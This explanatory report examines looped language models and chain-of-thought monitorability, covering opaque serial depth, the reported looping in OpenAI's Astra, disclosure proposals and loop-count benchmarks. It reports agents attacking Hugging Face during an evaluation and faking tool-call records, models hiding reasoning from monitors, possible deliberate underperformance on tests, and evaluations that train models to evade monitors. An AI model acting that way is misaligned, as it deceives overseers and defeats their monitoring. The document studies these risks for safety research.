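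With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer has 86 steps, so the 60-layer model has 5,160. If the model runs 28 of its layers twice and the other 32 once, it makes 88 layer passes. If it runs those 28 layers 32 times, it makes 32 + 28 × 32 = 928.

| What runs before each token | Layer passes | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers once | 60 | 5,160 |
| 28 of the layers twice, the rest once | 88 | 7,568 |
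| 28 of the layers six times, the rest once | 200 | 17,200 |
| 28 of the layers 32 times, the rest once | 928 | 79,808 |

No open-weight model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000. With two loops, the model is well within the range of existing models. With six it is just above 17,000, and with 32 it is more than four times as deep as any open-weight model that reasons in writing.

Ordinary scaling would take a long time to reach the same depths. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of their active parameters. Combined with the growth in training computation, this suggests that depth increases by about 22% a year. At that rate, running 28 layers twice adds as much depth as about two years of growth, and running them 32 times adds as much as about 14 years.

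The number of loops alone can still be misleading. By the same formula, Huginn at 32 loops has a depth of about 11,000 for a text of 4,096 tokens. This is less than the depth of the deepest open models, because Huginn stores only eight layers and loops only four of them. But Huginn is a recurrent-depth model, so its user can double the number of loops without retraining. For such models, Redwood Research recommends mainly tracking the greatest depth in actual use.

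This is one reason some people object even to small numbers of loops. After reports that OpenAI's Astra model used looping, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

The same calculation lets us compare a looped model with a question tree. The table uses the tree with independent sub-questions and treats each call as one forward pass of the 60-layer model.

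| System | Serial depth | Opaque serial depth | Readable text before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tree | 56,760 | 5,160 | 363 sub-answers |
| Distilled model | 5,160 | 5,160 | None |
| Distilled model that writes ten reasoning tokens | 56,760 | 5,160 | Ten tokens |
| Distilled model that loops its whole stack eleven times | 56,760 | 56,760 | None |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high serial depth but low opaque serial depth. The tree meets both aims. The looped model matches the tree's serial depth, but its steps aren't readable. A tree would have the same problem if its calls exchanged hidden vectors instead of text, since no readable text would interrupt the critical path.

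### Disagreement over readable nodes

The results depend heavily on which nodes count as readable, which is open to reasonable disagreement. Some models reason with blends of tokens, averaging the vectors of several likely next words and feeding in the average, so that no single word appears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these blends as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because such averages don't appear in pretraining. For a 60-layer model that produces 1,000 blends before its answer, the depth is 5,160 if the blends count as readable and more than 5 million if they count as opaque.

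The two groups have less room to disagree about loops, because neither expects the vectors inside a forward pass to be readable by default. They could still disagree if researchers learned to read the state after each loop well enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first test might then count these states as readable, which would reduce the opaque depth to about that of a single loop. Sheffield and colleagues' rule would still count them as opaque.

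People may also be unable to follow the reasoning in a node that is marked as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and then revises them. If the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that it changed but not why. A good sub-answer in a question tree includes its reasons, but the depth measure doesn't account for this.

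### Capacity and use

A deep model doesn't necessarily reason deeply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 steps of depth from a normalisation procedure that repeats many times in each of its 61 layers. The procedure handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't plan. Redwood Research accepts that this is a flaw in its measure of depth.

Another example is Huginn's second failed training run, in which 32 loops computed no more than a single loop would. In theory the definition handles this case, since a circuit for one loop would compute the same function. But the algorithm follows the connections in the design and would count all 32 loops.

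Even when hidden steps do useful computation, people may be able to find out what they do. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, passes hidden vectors from one draft to the next, which gives it a high depth under Redwood Research's rule. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model still keeps most of the transparency benefits of a chain of thought, but warns that this may not hold for future models that reason in hidden vectors.

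The usual reply is that a safety argument needs a limit on capacity. If a plan takes more sequential steps than a model can do silently, the model has to write some of it down, whatever its training has encouraged. Evidence that a deep model writes honestly today is weaker, because further training might make it less honest. Redwood Research expects this to happen much more easily in a model with high opaque depth. It points out that developers already put some pressure on models to keep bad intentions out of the chain of thought, for instance by training on outputs produced by the same weights as the reasoning.

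This reply works only as far as the measured depth reflects reasoning that a model could do. A developer could test that directly by checking which problems a model solves without a chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used this test as one of two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI. They found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so models can use extra capacity for such reasoning. They also expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

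Direct tests also have problems. A model told to answer immediately may not use its full ability, or may deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning it for the test can bring out its full ability but may also teach it something new. A company can run these tests only after paying for training, but it can calculate depth from a design. The two methods complement each other, and where they disagree, the test results are more informative about the model being tested.

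### When written reasoning misleads

Losing the chain of thought would matter less if it were already unreliable. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* reports an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Someone reading their reasoning would usually have missed what influenced the answer.

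But using a hint takes very few steps, so the models had no need to write about it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that on harder tasks, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe tests with such tasks, where models could do well only by reasoning in writing. When researchers looked for prompts that would make the models hide what they were doing from a monitor, the models struggled to hide it and still solve the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would teach them to do both.

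Some evidence also suggests that models don't rely on a private code. If they did, rewording a chain of thought should destroy the hidden content and make the reasoning less useful. Redwood Research cites a test from Anthropic's report on its Mythos model. Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on either the original reasoning or a paraphrase, and performance was similar. In other research, rewording the reasoning of models without such training moderately reduced their performance, partly because it removed words that express doubt.

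The hint experiment therefore seems to count against loops more than for them. It shows how little of a model's reasoning may appear in its text when the relevant thinking fits within a forward pass, and loops would let longer reasoning fit there too. It also weakens the case for existing models, which can already do thousands of steps between tokens. Readable text is useful evidence about the part of the reasoning that doesn't fit into those steps.

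### Making depth public

Outsiders can calculate the depth of open-weight models, but they don't know the designs of most leading models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have AI companies report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their strongest models, meaning every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. The range would include internal prototypes so that outsiders could learn about a new architecture before a company builds its products on it.

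Companies could give a model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's, with both calculated in the same way. This would avoid confusion between methods of calculating depth and reveal less about the design. OpenAI's chief scientist has already made a similar comparison, saying that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would verify such figures. They wouldn't necessarily have to see the architecture, because they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to the evaluators.

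Besides depth, Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how their agents communicate and whether the agents store memories as text or as hidden vectors. Depth alone could miss agents that exchange parts of their KV caches, for example, because they would communicate in a form people can't read while adding little depth.

The proposal also calls for regular tests, perhaps every six months. In one design, testers give a model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor catching it. They first tell the model to avoid detection, then search for better prompts, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor, in case it was underperforming on purpose. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments.

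Each company would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers a risk to monitorability, what evidence would show that they are acceptable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The proposal sets no maximum depth, so a company whose model had a depth of 79,808 could comply if it reported the figure and explained why it had accepted that depth.

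## The case that a few loops cost little

A model that runs 28 of its 60 layers twice makes 88 layer passes for each token, the same number as an ordinary model with 88 layers. Developers have added layers for years without anyone calling it a safety problem. If the number of sequential steps determines how much a model can reason without writing its reasoning out, the two models should worry people equally.

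Scott Alexander explains this defence on Astral Codex Ten with a four-layer transformer that runs its second and third layers three times. Each token then goes through eight layers, so the model is no worse for monitoring than an ordinary eight-layer transformer. Suppose that working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers. A 100-layer model that loops all its layers ten times can finish the plan without writing anything, but so can a model with 1,000 separate layers. By this reasoning, developers should avoid both designs, and a small increase in depth is equally acceptable whether it comes from loops or from added layers.

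*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* likewise sees no inherent difference in difficulty between monitoring a 32-layer model looped twice and monitoring a 64-layer model run once. Its author guesses that the looped model is slightly easier to monitor, because shared weights limit what it can compute. Raschka adds that looping doesn't itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger ordinary model.

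The comparison between loops and layers is convincing at equal depth, but it doesn't show that a small increase in depth is harmless. Ordinary scaling may already have made models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, making the larger ones both deeper and wider, and compared them at equal scores on mathematics, science and coding.

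In general, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reached a similar score with less reasoning. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the small model a "monitorability tax". The experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width, and OpenAI trained each model only once. Still, it suggests that defenders of looping should claim only that a few loops reduce monitorability about as much as building larger models already has.

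### The report on Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. The claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). The Information also wrote that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Its article, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor*, said that the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more concerned that developers would take the technique much further.

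Many early commenters assumed a more drastic change. Some described Astra as using "neuralese", a term for reasoning in hidden vectors that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on X about four hours after the story appeared. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his main claim, that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

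Pachocki did not say in his statement whether Astra uses loops. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny it, and that OpenAI referred further questions to his post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. That nearly confirms that Astra uses loops. Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, wrote that he would neither confirm nor deny the reporting.

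Pachocki also said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a short section on data and training that doesn't mention loops. Its change log lists revisions up to 29 September, none of them about the architecture.

OpenAI employees were firmer in denying that Astra reasons in neuralese. Micah Carroll called the belief that it does false and warned that this belief could start a race to the bottom. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and now at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a recurrent model at frontier scale would be one of the darkest in the current AI era. He said that day had not come. His statement is consistent with the report about loops only if "recurrent" means something stronger than looping, such as carrying a hidden state from token to token through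 a whole answer.

The number of loops is also unknown. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four. Pachocki's statement limits Astra's depth but not the number of loops. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it was 120, the figure Alexander uses as an illustration, Astra could make up to 240 layer passes per token. It could then run a stack of 120 layers twice, 80 layers three times or 60 layers four times. A 60-layer model that looped only four of its layers could run those four 46 times. An ordinary model with 200 separate layers would also fit the statement.

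Redwood Research expects ordinary scaling to increase depth by 22% a year. At that rate, depth would double in the three and a half years between GPT-4's release and Astra's, so even twice GPT-4's depth would not be unusual. But that rate is a projection, and the depth of open-weight models has grown more slowly. It also isn't clear how deep OpenAI's models were just before Astra, so the increase could have come gradually or all at once.

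### Precedent and later increases

Some critics object to even a small step in this direction. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI safety standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The norm he had in mind is less definite than that, because Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had urged developers to study how to preserve monitorability. Their paper discussed Huginn, so OpenAI must have known about the concern over loops.

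Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still found the direction worrying. He said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to help set a precise technical standard for the industry. Pachocki and Carroll also worried about a race, but thought exaggerated reports could start one by convincing competitors that OpenAI had already given up on monitoring. Both sides therefore have reason to want the actual depth made public.

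It is less clear whether other companies plan to follow. The Turkish news site Mynet reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique, but it relies on TechCrunch's summary of the original article in The Information and includes no statement from either company. Discussing looping also falls far short of training a frontier model with it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said publicly that he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but that a "slippery slope" to a large number of loops would be very bad.

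Another objection is that loops are easier to add than layers. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warned that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could greatly increase the recurrence and destroy the value of monitoring. OpenAI might also have trained Astra with many loops and limited how many it uses. Pachocki's statement doesn't clearly rule this out, because he didn't say whether the limit applies only to the present settings or to everything the trained model can do.

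This weakens the equivalence with ordinary layers. A company that wants a deeper ordinary model has to pay for the added depth throughout pretraining, and it can't add depth when the model is in use. With a looped model, it can do most of the training with few loops and raise the number later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that the two designs are equally concerning at the same maximum depth, but argues that looped models are more worrying overall because a company is much more likely to reach extreme depth with loops than with separate layers.

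In its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. This commitment has the advantage of covering declines caused by things other than loops, but the quoted passage doesn't specify the limit, and outsiders can't check the commitment without knowing it.

Achiam objected to treating readable reasoning as a principle. He thought it was too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety, so a strategy that depended on it would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break a useful method early when nothing was ready to replace it. Shavit's reply seems right, but it doesn't establish how much performance a company should give up to keep the method working for another year or two.

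### How much extra depth would matter

Whether a factor of two is small depends on how much hidden reasoning a model needs to do something dangerous. Fabien Roger once proposed a threshold of about 100,000 sequential operations for saying that a model no longer relies mainly on text. By his count, GPT-3 uses about 400 per forward pass, so it would need 250 loops to reach the threshold. Geoffrey Irving objected that this was far too permissive and suggested a threshold in the hundreds, probably counted in layers. Roger's count is much coarser than Redwood Research's, so his threshold can't be compared directly with the depths given earlier.

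*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites two estimates that give very different impressions of the risk. In one study, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a model doing tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If that trend held, a model with twice the depth could do tasks about six times as long. The exact number is uncertain, because other differences between the models may have affected it. The extra layers in such comparisons also have their own weights, while loops reuse the same weights, so loops would probably help less.

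The other estimate, a rough calculation by Joey Yudelson, is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage. By that estimate, doubling the number of layers would make only a modest difference.

The post's author thinks that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to plan a reliable way around its monitors, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. He lowered his estimate of the reasoning required after OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. Some agents faked records of their tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to other software. An agent that can do this only has to work out silently how to fake the records. It can then do the rest of its planning where nobody is watching.

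A commenter replied that OpenAI had not been monitoring those agents, so the incident couldn't show that they had evaded oversight. The author agreed, but said it still revealed a simpler strategy than he had expected. That makes it harder to be confident that any particular depth is safe, including one close to that of current models.

### Why stop at a few loops

A company would have little reason to stop at two or four loops if each loop added almost no computation. Alexander's main explanation for stopping there is that each loop uses computation that could have produced more reasoning tokens. The table shows this trade-off for the 60-layer model, given enough computation for 60,000 layer passes during its written reasoning. It ignores the computation needed for attention and assumes that all layers need the same amount.

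| What runs for each token | Layer passes per token | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers once | 60 | 1,000 |
| 28 of the layers twice, the rest once | 88 | 682 |
| 28 of the layers six times, the rest once | 200 | 300 |
| 28 of the layers 32 times, the rest once | 928 | 65 |

Every row has a total of about 60,000 layers in sequence, so with a fixed budget, looping adds no serial depth to the reasoning as a whole. It gives each token more layers but leaves room for fewer tokens. This helps if each token improves enough to compensate, and Alexander infers that OpenAI found the best balance at two to four loops.

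He also argues that a loop helps less than a new layer. He compares looping to giving the same mathematician more time, and says a better-trained mathematician might do more in the original time. He asked an AI model to estimate the gain from doubling depth, and it answered 0.03 of a model generation with loops and about 0.25 with real layers. These numbers are guesses, but they agree in direction with the results of Schwethelm and colleagues.

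Training is another obstacle to unlimited looping. Models learn to reason in writing partly from human text, which includes many examples of people working through problems in words but none of useful reasoning in hidden vectors. Alexander therefore thinks developers can't yet train a model to loop until it has solved a hard problem, even though the architecture would allow it.

Published models fit this explanation so far. Huginn's average of 32 loops is still an outlier, since Ouro used four and the much larger GLM-5.4 uses two. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model released in July 2026, also used two. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has published a direct test of many loops at frontier scale.

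These reasons for restraint depend on current conditions, which could change. The hyperconnections that Schwethelm and colleagues tested made each loop more valuable, which would shift the best balance towards more loops. A company could also accept a higher cost per token for difficult work. Alexander explains why a company might stop at a few loops today, but the number may not stay low if training improves.

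### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's evaluations found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's, even when the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning.

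OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to loops. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki gives other reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning. Pachocki hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity can make up for some of the loss.

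Korbak said more explicitly that OpenAI believed the decline came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture changes or direct pressure on the chain of thought. He had found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations, this control was strongly correlated with how well models performed without written reasoning.

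The increase during reinforcement learning is some evidence for OpenAI's explanation, since a model's basic architecture normally doesn't change during that stage. But reinforcement learning could also teach a model to make better use of loops it already has. The correlation is weaker evidence against a role for loops, because extra depth can improve performance without written reasoning. Pachocki's point about pretraining has the same problem, since loops could be part of why pretraining improved. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that the decline looks too large for the rise in capability alone to explain, and lists changes in training data and accidental pressure on the chain of thought as other possible causes.

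Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. In an outside test described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra also performed far better than earlier OpenAI models without written reasoning, so its stated depth may be a poor guide to what it can do silently. These results don't isolate the effect of looping, because Astra differs from Sol in training and general ability and, reportedly, in architecture.

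If OpenAI is right, removing the loops would do little to restore monitorability. Mowshowitz considers this the worse possibility, because a company can reverse a design choice more easily than it can stop models from becoming harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI could test its claim by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing their monitorability. A third model with separate layers and the same depth as the looped one would test whether loops are no worse than ordinary layers.

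## Do trained models reason further when given more loops?

A company could raise a looped model's loop count after training, but this would help only if the model made good use of the extra loops. To test this, researchers keep the weights fixed, change the number of loops and compare the scores. In published language models, scores rise steeply over the first few loops, then level off or fall around the loop count used in training, or earlier. A small model trained on artificial puzzles did better, following longer chains of facts than any in its training.

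### Scores by number of loops

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with random loop counts that averaged about 32, then tested it at several fixed counts. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
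| 4 | 80.0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 93.9 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Easier tasks level off sooner. The score on SciQ, which mostly tests knowledge of scientific facts, is close to its peak by eight loops, while the MMLU score is still at chance. None of the five scores rises by a full point between 16 and 32 loops.

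Mathematics follows the same pattern. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Huginn on all 1,319 questions of GSM8K. Huginn solved 26.7% with 8 loops, 38.2% with 16, 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. The last two doublings added only about 12 and 8 correct answers, which could be due to chance. Going from 8 loops to 64 also slowed the model from 78.6 to 11.1 tokens per second.

Running Huginn with 64 loops is within its training range. Given the distribution of loop counts that Geiping and colleagues used, about one training step in twenty would have had 64 loops or more.

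Ouro gives a clearer test because most of its training used exactly four loops. Zhu and colleagues ran it with one to eight loops. The Thinking models in the table were fine-tuned to write out their reasoning before answering. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B base | MMLU, 2.6B base | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | AIME 2025, 2.6B Thinking |
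|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

With eight loops, the base models lose only two or three points from their peak, but the larger Thinking model loses about half its score. This may be because small errors add up over a long written answer. If the extra loops added a 0.01% risk of a fatal mistake at each token, a one-token answer would hardly be affected, but a 5,000-token answer would avoid such a mistake only about 61% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller Thinking model also writes out its reasoning and loses only about five points.

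Ouro trained with eight loops for its first three trillion tokens, then with four for the next 4.7 trillion. The later training seems to have tuned the model so closely to four loops that it no longer works as well with eight.

### What a rising curve can hide

Scores can rise with the number of loops for three reasons. Each loop adds computation, which might help even if the model did all of it in parallel. Each loop also adds sequential steps, which could allow a longer chain of reasoning. Finally, if a model trained with many loops stops after one or two, its output stage receives an unfinished state. More loops complete that state, which raises the score even on questions that need little reasoning.

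Part of the gain from extra loops may only make up for the model not being trained to work well with few loops. Training a second model for the smaller number of loops measures that part. Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn with the same number of parameters that ran the block only once, and compared the two after each had trained on 180 billion tokens. The last column below gives the twin's advantage over one-loop Huginn as a share of Huginn's total gain from running 32 loops.

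| Benchmark | Huginn, 1 loop | Twin, 1 pass | Huginn, 32 loops | Share of gain matched by twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 54.1 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 72% |
| ARC-Easy | 34.0 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 63% |
| HellaSwag | 29.2 | 37.3 | 48.8 | 42% |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 20% |

By this measure, repair accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain on SciQ but only a fifth of the gain on GSM8K. The loops therefore do more than repair on mathematics, though both models' scores were low at this stage. The models also wrote out their solutions, so the loops may have improved the written steps without replacing any of them.

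Nearly all of Huginn's improvement from further training was in the state it reaches after many loops. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its score on ARC-Easy rose by 16 points with 32 loops but by less than one point with one loop.

Separating the effect of more computation from the effect of more sequential steps is harder, because an ordinary loop adds both. One control runs the same number of layer passes in parallel, for example on pause tokens or on several sampled answers followed by a vote. Another compares two kinds of question that use the same number of facts. In one kind, each fact depends on the one before, and in the other, the model can look up each fact independently. If extra loops help only when the facts are dependent, the benefit comes from the additional sequential steps.

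### Chaining more facts than in training

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on questions that need a known number of dependent steps. An everyday example is "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", where a model first has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The transformers learned artificial facts of this kind and had to give the final answer without writing out the intermediate steps. Their looped block had four layers.

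The first experiment used two-step questions. The models saw 5% of the facts only on their own, never combined with others. A looped model learned to combine these facts, even with only two loops. An eight-layer model without shared weights never did, although it had the same depth and used the same amount of computation. It could complete the first step but not the second. An ordinary model may store an isolated fact only in its early layers, where the second step can't use it. A looped model runs those layers again, so the benefit here comes from reusing the weights and not from depth alone.

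The second experiment tested longer chains, in a world with 200 entities and 10 relations. Each question names a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. Training added longer chains only after the model had reached 95% accuracy on shorter ones. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 steps, and one trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16. When Kohli and colleagues ran the models with more loops after training, the first reached 17 steps and the second reached 24. Without the extra loops, the models struggled with chains longer than those in training.

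The eight-loop model had also seen longer chains in training, which could have helped it. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained further models on chains of at most 12 steps. With extra loops, the six-loop model reached 14 steps and the eight-loop model reached 19. A model whose loop count varied between two and eight during training also reached 19. In the main experiment, models trained with four loops or fewer did not reach longer chains when given extra loops.

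This is good evidence that extra loops can carry a computation further. The improvement is unlikely to come from repairing errors, because the models already answered questions within their training range well. It would still be useful to test whether the same amount of computation done in parallel helps less.

The gain is modest compared with what the theory allows. The model that learned 16 steps in eight loops covered two steps per loop. A model that combined neighbouring relations in pairs could in principle cover 256 steps in eight loops, but it would have to keep track of where each relation leads from all 200 entities, instead of following just one.

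In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 steps did well on 80, but the data allowed a shortcut. The end of the list of relations often nearly determined the final entity, so a model could ignore most of the chain. When Kohli and colleagues took a 60-step question and replaced the model's hidden states one at a time with those from another question, only the states for the last few relations had much effect on the answer. They then removed the shortcut by redesigning the data so that no relation led from two entities to the same one. The results of 19 and 24 steps come from the redesigned data.

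Running too many loops also hurt performance. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the model's score for the correct entity and its score for the strongest alternative. The margin grew with each loop, reached a peak and then shrank. Longer chains had lower peaks, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. Varying the number of loops in training slowed the decline. Feeding the input back in at every loop, as Huginn does, did not solve the problem.

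The exact chain lengths depend partly on the random seed. Among five models that used a standard initialization and differed only in seed, one gained nothing from extra loops, while another solved longer chains and showed no decline. The main results use an initialization chosen to make training more stable, but they still come from small models on one kind of puzzle.

### Why the gains stop

Some models stop improving because their hidden state reaches a fixed point, a state that the block returns unchanged. Near a fixed point, each loop multiplies a small deviation by a roughly constant factor. Over eight loops, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the deviation to 1/256 of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 makes it more than four times as large.

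Geiping and colleagues tracked Huginn's states for up to 128 loops on a few examples. The states of many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others, especially in harder questions, circled through a repeating pattern or kept drifting in one direction. Settling would explain why Huginn's scores level off without falling, because another loop produces the same prediction once the state stops changing.

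Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, studied how running extra loops can go wrong. They trained a single transformer layer, looped four times, to add two four-digit numbers, then ran it for more loops. The outcome depended on where the layer applied normalisation.

One design normalises the input to each update but not the running vector that the update is added to. The vector keeps growing, and after enough loops the output stage can no longer use it. The other design normalises the vector after each addition. This limits its size, but the model tends to settle at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer. Adding a separate prelude and coda, as in Huginn, changed neither tendency.

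Varying the number of loops during training helped the first design a great deal. It stayed accurate well beyond the loop counts it had trained with, although its state still drifted. The same change made the second design harder to train, and it sometimes failed to learn addition at all.

Yang, Han and colleagues therefore developed a training method called STARS, which combines random loop counts with a penalty on unstable states. STARS estimates how much the block would magnify a small change in the state, and the penalty pushes this factor down. On the addition task, accuracy stayed at 100% for every number of loops they tested. The extra loops did no harm, but this doesn't show that the model used them to reason further, since it had already solved the problem.

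They then applied STARS to the smaller Ouro model, using 400,000 mathematics problems. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

After STARS, performance dropped about half as much between four and eight loops as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model still did slightly worse with eight loops than with two. Given the range of loop counts used in fine-tuning, roughly a sixth of the batches would have used eight or more. A lack of training at eight loops therefore can't fully explain the decline, although this fine-tuning was very short compared with the trillions of tokens Ouro had processed with four loops.

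### How well stopping rules work

A good stopping rule would let a model use many loops where they help and avoid the decline elsewhere. Huginn's rule ends the loop when the prediction has nearly stopped changing. On MTBench, a test of conversation, the model scored 5.56 with this rule and 5.63 without it. On GSM8K, the scores differed by just over a point. Many tokens therefore don't need all the loops, and stopping early saves computation. But these results provide little evidence that harder tokens benefit from running longer.

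A prediction can also stop changing before the model has worked out the answer. Kohli and colleagues found that a rule of this kind often stopped too early on their chains of facts. They got better results by also requiring the model to be fairly confident. Their threshold for a change in the prediction was 20 times as large as Huginn's, so a stricter threshold might have prevented some of the early stops.

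Ouro's learned gate can vary the number of loops from token to token, which should give it an advantage over a fixed loop count. At an average of 2.5 loops, it scored about 64% on MMLU, or 66% after a separate training stage for the gate. Zhu and colleagues compared these scores with those for fixed loop counts and concluded that the gate was clearly better even without that stage. A fairer comparison is a model that chooses between two and three loops at random. It would score about 63.6%, given the fixed scores of 60.4% for two loops and 66.7% for three. The gate was therefore hardly better than chance before the extra training, and about two points better afterwards.

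*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) records the model's output after each of 32 loops for every question. This can show how often the model reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one, which average scores don't show. If this happens on many questions, a better stopping rule could help a lot, but if it is rare, the loops themselves need to improve.

### Looping only once

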